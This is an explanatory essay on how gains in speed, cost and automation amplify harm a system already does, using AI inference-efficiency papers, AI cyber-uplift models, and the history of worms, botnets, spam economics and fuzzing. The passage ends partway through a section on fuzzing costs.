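# How gains in speed, scale and automation amplify harm a system already does

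## What it means for efficiency to amplify harm

An efficiency gain lets a system do the same thing faster, more cheaply, in larger numbers or with less human work. If the system already does harm, or people already use it to do harm, more of the same activity can cause more of the same harm, even though the gain adds no new kind. Computer worms depended on this effect in the 1980s, before modern artificial intelligence, and it also occurs in government offices that let software decide benefit claims. It matters for AI because much AI research aims only to make existing models faster and cheaper to run.

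The people who do that research disagree about whether it carries any risk. *HCInfer* (Xu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run a large language model on a home computer whose graphics card is too small to hold it. One of the test models needs over 60 gigabytes of memory, and the card has 24. The usual remedies are to compress the model, which makes it less accurate, or to keep part of it in the computer's main memory, which is slow. HCInfer keeps a compressed model on the graphics card while the computer's main processor computes corrections. In their tests it ran up to 10.4 times as fast as the uncompressed model, and on one model it scored 2.3 to 5.2 percentage points higher than the best compressed version. The paper includes the checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which has a question about safeguards against misuse. Xu and colleagues answered that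 the question did not apply, because their method does not change what the available models can do and so has "a neutral risk impact in this area".

Lin, Pynadath and Zhang (2026), in *SEED*, also sped up language models but came to the opposite view. A language model normally runs through all its layers for every fragment of text it writes. SEED uses only the last two layers to predict several fragments ahead, then checks the predictions with the full model in a single pass. The average speed-up reached 2.7 times. Lin and colleagues wrote that this kind of efficiency can "amplify existing risks" such as spam, phishing messages, disinformation and fake reviews. They added that these risks are not unique to their method, and asked that future work on efficiency also check whether faster generation changes the scale of misuse.

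The HCInfer answer follows the custom of the field. The checklist's guidance says authors need not point out that a generic optimization method could help people train deepfake generators faster. It even lists better efficiency and accessibility among the possible ways to *reduce* harm. The answer is also literally true, since the sped-up model can do nothing that the original could not. But whether harm increases depends on what was limiting it before. If the main obstacle was the cost of running a model, Lin and colleagues are right. If it was something else, a faster model leaves harm about where it was, and "neutral" is a fair description.

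### Terms from computer security

Much of the evidence comes from computer security, where both attackers and defenders have automated their work for decades. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a program or input that uses such a flaw, and a patch is a software update that removes the flaw. A patch protects only the people who install it, so a vulnerability can keep causing damage long after a patch is available.

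Fuzzing is a way to look for vulnerabilities by feeding a program a very large number of generated inputs and watching for failures. It takes a lot of computing and comparatively little insight, so it is close to a pure case of efficiency. A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, who can, for instance, make them all flood a website with traffic at once. The harm comes from the number of devices, since each one does little by itself.

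An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token. The token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task, is therefore the main part of what an attempt costs. That cost can change a lot without any change in ability. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to reason more briefly. Its average answer on four sets of mathematics problems shrank from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, and its accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. Someone paying by the token would get about four answers for the old price of one. Prices per token also vary widely. Among the commercial models that Zeng and colleagues listed in September 2026, a million tokens of output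 cost from $0.50 to $180. Like the SEED team, Zeng and colleagues noted that their savings "may also lower the cost of misuse".

### Throughput uplift and capability uplift

Throughput uplift means more or faster attacks of a kind that was already possible, as when a gang sends ten thousand fraudulent emails a day instead of one thousand. Capability uplift means help that lets someone carry out an attack they could not carry out before, as when a model writes a working exploit for a teenager who could not write one. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms.

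When an efficiency gain lowers the cost of an attack, whether it counts as throughput uplift or capability uplift depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose an attack takes $50,000 of expert labor, and a cheaper model brings the price down to $50. This is throughput uplift for a well-funded group that was already paying for such attacks, but capability uplift for someone with only $50, who could not afford one before. HCInfer is a mild example. The owner of a 24-gigabyte graphics card used to choose between a slow model and a less accurate one. With HCInfer, they get close to the accuracy of the first and the speed of the second, so they can do more even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

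Efficiency gains that allow more retries can make an unlikely attack likely to succeed, even if no single attempt improves. If each attempt on a target has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and one who can make a hundred succeeds about 63% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because a model that fails for lack of some key idea will probably fail the same way on the hundredth try.

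*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem by adding another category. Besides "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "efficacy uplift" (a better chance that each one works), it tracks "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims. The paper looks for target uplift by modeling some attacks in pairs, such as ransomware against small firms and against large ones.

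### Counting the harm

The basic accounting is one multiplication:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

An attacker's money limits the number of attempts, unless something else limits it sooner:

attempts = budget ÷ cost per attempt, or the limit set by another bottleneck, whichever is smaller

A bottleneck is the step that limits how much a whole process can produce, whatever happens to the other steps.

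A hypothetical fraud ring spends $1,000 a month on fake invoices. Each attempt costs $2, so the ring makes 500 of them. One in a hundred succeeds, and the victim loses $300, so the expected harm is 500 × 0.01 × $300, or $1,500 a month. If the cost of an attempt halves, the same budget pays for 1,000 attempts and the expected harm doubles to $3,000, even though the invoices are no more convincing. But if one member of the ring has to answer every reply by hand and can keep up with the replies to at most 600 attempts, the expected harm stops at $1,800 a month, even if attempts become cheaper still.

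Murray and colleagues use a more detailed version of the same calculation. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, and they calculate the chance of success from the separate steps of an attack, all of which must work. They applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from human and simulated experts. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated harm above the baseline, meaning the harm expected with little or no help from AI. No single factor explained the rise in every case. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. One reason for caution is that the human experts, who worked through one of the nine scenarios, disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often each one tries, than about chances of success. This uncertainty matters here because efficiency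 gains act most directly on those quantities.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) avoids this difficulty with a shortcut, which is to count the extra AI-enabled attempts as a fraction of the attacks that already happen. It multiplies that count by the success rate of the extra attempts to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. This assumes that today's volume of attacks is a sensible basis for estimating tomorrow's. As the paper notes, volume may come to depend on what AI can do instead of how many attackers there are. A fixed fraction of the old volume would then be far too low.

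A price cut rarely applies to a whole attack. It applies to one step. If that step takes a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, the total cost falls to

1 − s + s/k

of what it was. (Computer engineers know the same formula, applied to time, as Amdahl's law.) Say that of the ring's original $2 per attempt, $1.20 goes on writing the invoice and $0.80 on addresses and bank accounts, so that s is 0.6. A model makes the writing ten times cheaper. The total falls to 1 − 0.6 + 0.06, or 0.46 of the old cost, which is $0.92. A tenfold gain on the step has made the whole attempt a bit more than twice as cheap. If the writing became free, the attempt would still cost $0.80.

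The formula partly settles the argument between the two papers. If SEED's full 2.7-times speed-up lowers the price of generating text by the same factor, a harmful activity that spends 10% of its budget on generating text becomes about 6% cheaper, which hardly anyone would notice. One that spends 95% becomes about 60% cheaper, so the same budget buys two and a half times as many attempts. Automated spam might be close to the second case, while a fraud that needs people on the telephone and accounts to receive the money is much closer to the first.

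### Why harm need not rise in proportion

Even when the cost of a whole attempt is known, halving it does not necessarily double the harm. Four factors affect how much the harm changes, and one of them makes it worse.

Speeding up one step of a process often makes another step the bottleneck. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) models a chain of steps in which the slowest sets the pace. If three steps can handle 3, 1 and 4 cases an hour, the chain handles 1. Speeding up the outer two doesn't change that, and speeding up the middle one tenfold raises output only to 3, because the first step is now the slowest. Phetmanee proves that output rises only if every step tied for slowest improves. If people must do some of the steps at their old pace, output can't exceed the pace of the slowest of those steps, however fast the machines are. These are theorems about an idealized chain, with no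 data behind them, and real attacks have parallel branches and shortcuts. AI may also speed up the human steps somewhat, which would raise the limit on output. Still, a useful first question about any announced speed-up is whether it applies to the slowest step.

Targets also run out. Suppose a network has 1,000 vulnerable machines and each attempt hits one of them at random. An attacker reaches about 632 different machines after 1,000 attempts and about 865 after 2,000. Doubling the attempts raises the number of victims by only 37%, because more attempts land on machines the attacker already holds. A trick aimed at people can run out of victims in a similar way, if those who would fall for it do so early.

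The opposite effect comes from attacks that used to be unprofitable. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to make than one for a program with 10 million users, but far from a thousand times cheaper. So criminals have mostly left small programs alone, even though these are often the worst defended. In an invented example, attacking a small program would yield $3,000, but the exploit costs $10,000, so nobody attacks. Halving the cost to $5,000 changes nothing, but halving it again to $2,500 makes every program of that kind worth attacking. Anyone who extrapolated from the first cut would have wrongly concluded that cost does not matter.

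In practice programs differ in value, so the jump would look more like a steep slope, as falling costs make one group of targets after another profitable. Carlini and colleagues expect the same thing to happen with the effort spent on each victim. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, treats everyone alike because nobody could afford to study a million victims one at a time. A cheap enough model could study each of them, and it would not have to be very reliable. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that did not exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the income. This reasoning applies to criminals who want money, and less to spies or people who attack out of curiosity or conviction, since they don't base their decisions on profit.

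Finally, a tool that makes vulnerabilities easier to find also helps defenders, because the software's owner can use it to find flaws and then patch them. Phetmanee shows that the balance shifts toward the attacker only if the attacker's output grows by a larger factor than the defender's. But the two sides can have different bottlenecks. If an attacker's slowest step was finding flaws and a defender's slowest step is getting patches installed, then finding flaws faster helps the attacker but not the defender. Phetmanee's model also treats the two sides as independent, but they affect each other. For example, attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was.

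## Worms and botnets, from 1988 to today

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Robert T. Morris released the first one to cause widespread trouble on the evening of November 2, 1988, when the internet had about 60,000 computers. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, roughly estimates that it affected 3,000 to 6,000 of them, or 5% to 10%. The worm got in through flaws in common Unix programs and by guessing passwords from lists of ordinary words. Some sites reported that it guessed more than half of their passwords this way.

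Most of the trouble came from the number of copies. The worm kept reinfecting machines it already held, and the copies piled up until some machines could do no other work. Cleaning up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*

People stopped the worm by hand, improvising a cure in about a day. Researchers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures less than 12 hours after the worm was discovered, and by the next evening they had posted patches for all the flaws it used. Some administrators had disconnected their sites to keep the worm out, which also kept them from receiving the instructions for removing it.

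### How a worm grows

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, which Microsoft had patched on June 26. Because of a bug, every copy of the first version worked through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly retried machines that earlier copies had already tried. It spread slowly and did little damage. On July 19 a second version appeared, nearly identical except that each copy chose its own random addresses. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute. The second version used the same flaw to break into the same kind of machine, but it wasted far fewer attempts.

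Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this growth with a model long used for epidemics. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected so far. Let K be the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost every target is still free. Later on, a share a of the targets it finds already have the worm, so each infected machine gains only K × (1 − a) new ones per hour. Multiplying by the share of machines doing the searching gives the overall rate of growth:

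da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The solution is the logistic curve

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where t is the time in hours and T is the moment when the worm holds half of the vulnerable machines. While a is small, growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/K hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). As a approaches 1, growth slows to nothing, because there is hardly anyone left to infect. The model ignores patching during the outbreak and treats all machines as equally fast and equally reachable, which they weren't.

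The model still fitted Code Red fairly well. Staniford and colleagues got a K of 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Moore, Shannon and Brown used 1.6, which gives 26 minutes. Later papers on the Slammer worm put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes. The longest estimate is about 60% longer than the shortest, but all are in the tens of minutes.

K is the number of attempts an infected machine makes per hour, times the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine. If a worm makes attempts twice as fast, K doubles and the worm reaches any given share of its targets in half the time. In the model, the extra speed adds no victims, because the worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine at either speed. In practice, a faster worm can infect more machines because people have less time to patch or disconnect them.

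Code Red showed how people use that time. It was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on July 19 and start again on August 1, and news outlets covered its expected return heavily. From July 24, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 randomly chosen victims of the first outbreak every day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. Only about 32% had when the worm came back. The figure rose to 64% after the second outbreak began. Staniford and colleagues had inferred from the worm's slower growth in August that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the machines by then. The survey is better evidence because Moore and colleagues checked the machines directly. It also fits the roughly 275,000 infections on the first day of August, about three quarters of the July total.

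### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database software through a flaw for which a patch had been available since the previous July. Like Code Red, it tried random addresses. A copy of Code Red had to wait for each address to answer, and managed about 11 attempts a second. Slammer didn't need an answer, so each copy could send as fast as its internet connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that each copy averaged about 4,000 attempts a second early on, some 360 times Code Red's rate.

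In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. The growth model gives a similar figure. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, one random attempt in 57,000 would find a target. At 4,000 attempts a second, each copy would find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the infected population would double about every 10. There were probably more than 75,000 vulnerable machines, which would bring the calculated doubling time closer to the measured one.

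Going from one machine to 75,000 takes slightly more than 16 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, that is about two minutes and 20 seconds. Slammer didn't have to wait for replies, but it took longer than this because its own traffic used up the bandwidth on many networks. After about three minutes it reached its peak of 55 million attempts a second across the whole internet, and then its growth slowed. If 75,000 machines had all kept up 4,000 attempts a second, the total would have been 300 million, more than five times the actual peak. Slammer still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

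It probably infected fewer machines than Code Red had, as expected if the number of vulnerable machines determines the final total. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses, which is a minimum because errors in the worm's random number generator hid some machines from their monitors.

Slammer did its damage through the traffic it sent, since it carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists canceled flights, the failure of data-entry terminals at the emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington, and the loss of part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Most of the disruption occurred inside organizations with infected machines, because one machine sending at full speed could fill the whole site's connection or crash its network equipment.

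Network operators reacted quickly by the standards of 1988. Within an hour, many were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognize and used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues point out that this relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. A worm with Code Red's 37-minute doubling time would only have roughly tripled in that hour. Staniford and colleagues had predicted worms as fast as Slammer the year before, and had argued that no response involving people could keep up with the fastest of them. After Slammer, the researchers concluded that defenses against worms had to be automatic.

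They also noticed that faster worms put less common software at risk. A program with fewer than 20,000 installations had seemed fairly safe, because worms trying addresses at random so rarely found one. A worm as efficient as Slammer could infect all 20,000 in under an hour. Speed adds no victims among the machines a worm would have reached anyway, but it can make a worm worth releasing against machines that slower worms would never have reached in useful numbers. Carlini and colleagues describe the same kind of threshold for the cost of exploits.

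### Hijacked machines for hire

Slammer gave its author no control over the machines it infected. Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped spreading after ten minutes and left its author in control of 75,000 machines for later use. Botnet operators wanted that kind of lasting control, and by the late 2000s they were using it to send most of the world's junk email.

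A botnet makes each additional message almost free because the owners of the hijacked machines pay for the hardware, electricity and internet connection. The operator pays only to acquire and manage the machines. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, reports market prices from around 2011 of roughly $200 per thousand hijacked machines in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. *Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), cites anecdotal reports that spam delivery could be rented for a little under $80 per million messages. Advertising by paper mail cost $250 to $1,000 for only a thousand pieces.

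Measures against spam helped increase its volume. After mail providers began to block addresses known to send spam, spammers moved to botnets, whose addresses were not yet blocked. They also varied their text and sent more messages once filters could recognize the old text. One estimate from 2008 put the total volume of spam at over 120 billion messages a day.

To find out how much spam earned, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm. They ran some of the machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the machines sending the spam, and changed the links in some of the emails to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. They sent no additional spam. Their copy of the spammers' online pharmacy never took payment details, so they counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

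Almost 350 million pharmacy emails sent over 26 days produced 28 sales worth $2,731.88, or about one sale for every 12 million emails. By comparison, about 2% of people who receive paper advertising respond to it.

The campaign brought in a little under $8 per million messages. Spammers usually worked on commission for an online store and kept about half, so the sender's share was about $4. The campaign would have lost money at the rental price of $80 per million, and Kanich and colleagues calculated that delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worthwhile. Because Storm kept sending anyway, they concluded that its operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, at a cost of little more than the wages of two or three good programmers. Sending at their own cost instead of the rental price made the business workable without any improvement in the emails.

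The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity. At that share, the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in $7,000 to $9,500 a day, or about $3.5 million a year if it never paused. They extrapolated from 28 sales by one botnet and warned strongly against using their rates in other contexts. The estimate is still a useful check on the claim, circulating at the time, that Storm was making "millions and millions of dollars every day".

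Storm's operators also used spam to grow the botnet, sending emails that tempted people to download its software. By the same extrapolation, these campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day. The new machines could then send more spam, so the botnet grew much as a worm does, except that each infection required a person to fall for the trick.

Automated defenses limited the cycle. Of the 40,864 hijacked machines that sent back delivery reports, 81% were on a single widely used blacklist. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and the rest were typically listed within an hour and a half. But many mail systems did not use such lists, and some seemed to have no effective filtering.

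Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a general explanation for such tiny success rates in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). An attack on millions of people pays only if the cost per person is close to zero, which rules out any individual effort. An attack that takes individual effort pays only if the targets are worth far more than average and the attacker can identify them beforehand. Most people are not worth the effort, so they face only cheap, crude attacks, which nearly always fail. Storm fits this argument, since its operators earned $4 per million messages and couldn't have afforded even a second of human attention for each recipient. But the argument depends on individual attention staying expensive, and Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make it cheaper.

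Spam also harmed people who never bought anything, and they bore nearly all of the burden through filtering, wasted time and overloaded mail servers. Kanich and colleagues describe the anti-spam business as a multi-billion-dollar industry, while one of the best-known botnets was earning perhaps a few million dollars a year from its main product. The burden depended more on the number of messages sent than on the number of sales, and botnets multiplied the number of messages.

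### Three banks

Besides sending email, a spammer needed domain names, web hosting, someone to ship the goods and a bank to accept card payments. Levchenko and colleagues set out to learn which of these was hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, traced the sites behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for pills, replica watches, software and similar goods. The card records for 76 purchases led to 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the volume of spam.

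Domain names and hosting were also fairly concentrated. One registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for less than a dollar, and could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked machines. Opening a new merchant account, however, took days or weeks of checks by the bank and the card network, and few banks would knowingly take on such customers. Four months later, many of the sellers were still using the same banks.

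These banks could presumably have processed many more sales, so they did not limit spam the way bandwidth limited Slammer. Sales stayed low because almost nobody wanted to buy. But if the banks had closed the accounts, payment would immediately have become the bottleneck, and cheaper email would not have widened it.

It is unclear whether that would have ended spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) called the idea an exaggeration, since spammers had recovered from major disruptions before. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed the control servers of several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight. By the following spring it was back near its old level, because the machines remained hijacked and the operators could find new servers or build new botnets. Levchenko and colleagues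 would reply that hosting was easy to replace and banks were not. They have good evidence that banks were hard to replace, but their study did not test what happens when a bank closes the accounts. Spammers who made money in other ways, such as by spreading malicious software, would not have needed those banks.

### Floods of traffic

Some of Storm's machines could not send email because their connections blocked it, but Kanich and colleagues note that they were still useful for flooding websites with traffic. A flood does harm without a buyer or a bank, so the limits that kept spam's returns so low don't apply to it. The harm depends on how much traffic the botnet can send and how much the target can handle.

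Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, consisted mostly of cameras, routers and video recorders. It got into them by trying a short list of default passwords that manufacturers had set and owners had never changed, a cruder version of the password guessing in the Morris worm. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Manos Antonakakis and colleagues, reports that it took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and later peaked at about 600,000. Reaching 65,000 takes 16 doublings, about as many as Slammer needed, but each took Mirai about 75 minutes on average. Slammer spread within minutes, before people could respond. Mirai could spread more slowly and still meet little human response, because few people check whether their camera is attacking someone.

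In September 2016 Mirai sent 623 gigabits of traffic per second to the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs and forced it offline for days. The next month it attacked Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system, and for several hours many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. These sites were affected because they all relied on Dyn, although they had nothing to do with the insecure cameras that Mirai used.

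The floods have since become far larger. In late 2025 Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks, recorded one of 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the one against Krebs. It attributed the flood to the Aisuru botnet, which it estimated at one to four million devices. The attack lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically. Cloudflare has an incentive to report huge attacks and easy victories, but it would have struggled to hide a flood that knocked out major sites.

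Damage did not grow in proportion to attack size. The attack on Dyn did far more visible harm than a much larger flood nine years later, because by then defenders had more capacity and responded automatically. But a small organization with a one-gigabit connection and no such protection goes offline under a flood of one gigabit per second. Even the attack on Krebs was hundreds of times larger than needed to take it offline. A bigger botnet does no more damage to each such victim, but its operator can split it up and attack many of them at once.

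## Fuzzing: automated bug finding, from 1988 to today

Code Red and Slammer spread through flaws that someone had already found. Finding such flaws used to take an expert who read the code closely. In the fall of 1988, around the time of the Morris worm, University of Wisconsin–Madison professor Barton Miller gave his operating systems class a project that needed much less expertise and much more repetition.

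The idea for fuzzing came during a storm, when a member of Miller's group was working from home over a telephone line and the rain added stray characters to the commands. To the group's surprise, these characters crashed ordinary programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So then tested the effect deliberately, as they describe in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). They wrote a program called fuzz, which produced strings of up to 100,000 random characters, and fed its output to 88 Unix utilities, including text editors, compilers and the mail program. Only crashes and hangs counted as failures, so nobody had to work out what the correct output was, and scripts could do nearly all of the work.

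Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed, depending on the version of Unix. The lowest figure came from a commercially tested version sold by IBM, on which 12 of 49 failed. One of the bugs came from copying input into a fixed space in memory without checking that it fits, a careless practice that had also let the Morris worm in.

Some early Unix developers already knew about this weakness. One of them, Douglas McIlroy, recalled in an exchange with McVoy (2022) that Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of Unix, had once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed, and nobody felt motivated to fix them. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) remember the academic reviews of Miller's paper as "outright hostile and insulting".

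The 2020 paper repeats the experiment on modern systems. On Linux, 9 of 74 utilities failed (12%), compared with 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD, another free relative of Unix (19%). These rates are lower than in the first study, but the Linux and macOS rates are higher than the 9% found for Linux in 1995 and the 7% for macOS in 2006. The comparison with those later studies is unfair to the newer programs because the 2020 tests used larger inputs, up to about 100 million characters. Three of the nine Linux failures needed a larger input than any in the earlier studies, and without them the rate is 8%, about the same as in 1995. Some of the bugs were more than 20 years old. Five utilities that had failed in earlier studies failed again, each for a new reason, so programmers had fixed the old bugs but introduced or missed others.

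### Fuzzing becomes an industry

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects structured input. If the program first checks that a file has the right header, nearly every random file fails that check, and the code after it goes untested.

Microsoft's SAGE, from the late 2000s, gets past such checks by analyzing the program. It runs the program on a valid file, records the conditions that the file met, and calculates new files that would make the program follow a different path. This takes more computing per input but wastes far fewer inputs. Microsoft credited SAGE with saving millions of dollars during the development of Windows 7.

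American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, makes random changes to a sample file and tracks which parts of the program run. If a changed file reaches new code, AFL keeps it and makes further changes to it. This method, called coverage-guided fuzzing, can reach deeper into a program in small steps without a description of the file format. AFL was free, and a user needed little more than a sample file and a command to run. It has found hundreds of significant bugs in widely used software.

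In December 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was trying 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities, in 47 projects. By May 2025, according to its own count, OSS-Fuzz had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

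People still had to write the fuzz targets, small test programs that pass the generated inputs to one part of a project's code. Code without a target went untested, however many machines Google had. In 2023 Google began using language models to write the targets. A model drafts a target, corrects it until it compiles and runs, and later checks whether any crash comes from a fault in the project or in the target itself. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that these targets reached 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

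The new targets exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for two decades. In 2026 a similar independent project, FuzzingBrain, generated 472 test programs in two weeks for 58 libraries related to the Chrome browser. It reported 30 vulnerabilities to the libraries' maintainers, who had confirmed 16 by the time of the project's update.

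### Why ten times the machines do not find ten times the bugs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that a fuzzer running on twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding more new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, and each additional bug might require doubling the number again.

The reason is that some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose one random input in 1,000 triggers a program's first bug, one in 2,000 the second, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. A machine that tries a million inputs a day finds about 11 bugs on the first day. Adding a second machine doubles the number of inputs but raises the total to only about 12.

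| Machines | Bugs found in a day | Time to find as many as one machine finds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11 | 24 hours |
| 2 | about 12 | 12 hours |
| 32 | about 16 | 45 minutes |
| 1,024 | about 21 | 84 seconds |

The chance of finding a particular rare bug rises nearly in proportion to the number of machines at first, then levels off once the fuzzer is likely to find it. The number of machines needed to keep finding new bugs grows exponentially because each new bug is rarer than the last.

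Böhme and Falk used more than four years of computing time and nearly 300 programs. For a set of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, they calculated that 512 machines would cut the average time to find the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. They got this figure by dividing the times recorded in single runs, not by running 512 machines. The calculation assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so real machines would take longer. Most of their measurements are of how much code the fuzzer reached, and they counted few actual vulnerabilities.

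Extra machines helped even less on some programs. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. However, the need for exponentially more machines depends on bugs varying in rarity roughly as they do in the invented program. If all the remaining bugs were equally rare, or only one were left, extra machines would help almost in proportion to their number until the fuzzer was likely to find them.

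The totals from OSS-Fuzz fit the pattern. OSS-Fuzz found between five and six potential vulnerabilities per project in its first five months, and 13 vulnerabilities per project in up to eight and a half years. This comparison is rough because many projects joined late and programmers kept adding code with new bugs.

Making a random search faster has the same effect as adding machines. In the invented program, a fuzzer that runs ten times as fast finds about 15 bugs a day instead of 11. If its owner splits the day among ten similar programs that nobody has fuzzed before, it finds about 110. So extra speed helps most in programs that people haven't already searched hard. Carlini and colleagues expect cheaper exploits to draw criminals toward small, neglected programs, which are also where faster fuzzing would find the most new bugs.

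A smarter fuzzer can do better because it improves the odds of hitting a bug. Security practitioners told Böhme and Falk that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the resources needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. The OpenSSL flaw is an extreme case. Google believes that none of the human-written targets could have exposed it, so running those targets on more machines would not have helped. A person could presumably have written the missing target, but nobody had. The model that wrote it saved labor, although the result looked like a new ability to anyone watching the fuzzer.

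### Did fuzzing favor defenders?

The usual argument that it did is that a program's owner can run the fuzzer first, on the source code, and fix what it finds before anyone else looks. Going first helps a lot because the computing needed grows exponentially with the number of bugs found. Suppose the owner of the invented program runs 1,024 machines for a day and fixes the 21 or so bugs they find. An attacker who then runs one machine for a day has about one chance in 700 of finding anything. Even an attacker with 1,024 machines would find only about one bug on average.

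Böhme and Falk give a similar example on a larger scale. In their example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then runs 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five more. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines would find another in a month at about 15% or less. That looks too low, because five bugs for a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 per doubling. But few attackers have 5 million machines, so the argument still holds.

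A defender with the source code can build in markers that guide a fuzzer like AFL, and checks that make the program crash on memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. But if the software is open source, attackers have the code too and can run the same free tools. The defender's remaining advantages are an early start and the ability to fix the program for everyone.

Many defenders did not use fuzzers. In 2020, Miller's group, who were outsiders with a very simple tool, could still break 24 utilities, some of them through bugs that the owners could have found the same way decades earlier. Most of these failures were probably not serious, since a crash on random input does not necessarily give an attacker access.

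Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, let attackers read encrypted communication. A year later, the security researcher Hanno Böck showed that AFL could have found it. Shellshock, a group of serious flaws in Bash, became public in September 2014. Many web servers used Bash to process requests, and attackers could use the flaws to run their own commands on a server. AFL, then ten months old, exposed several of these flaws without any special knowledge of Bash. As with Code Red, many owners were slow to install patches. Two years after Heartbleed became public, the search engine Shodan still listed 238,000 vulnerable machines.

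Public totals of the flaws found by fuzzing leave out those that attackers found and kept secret, which nobody can count. The totals do show that maintainers who fuzzed their projects continuously and fixed the bugs they found removed thousands of vulnerabilities. There is much less reason to think that fuzzing helped defenders more than attackers where maintainers did not fuzz their software or users did not install the patches.

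### From finding bugs to fixing them

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into a one-time cost of setting up (C), a cost for each input tried (X) and a cost for handling each bug found (Y). In simplified form, for N inputs and B bugs,

total cost = C + N × X + B × Y

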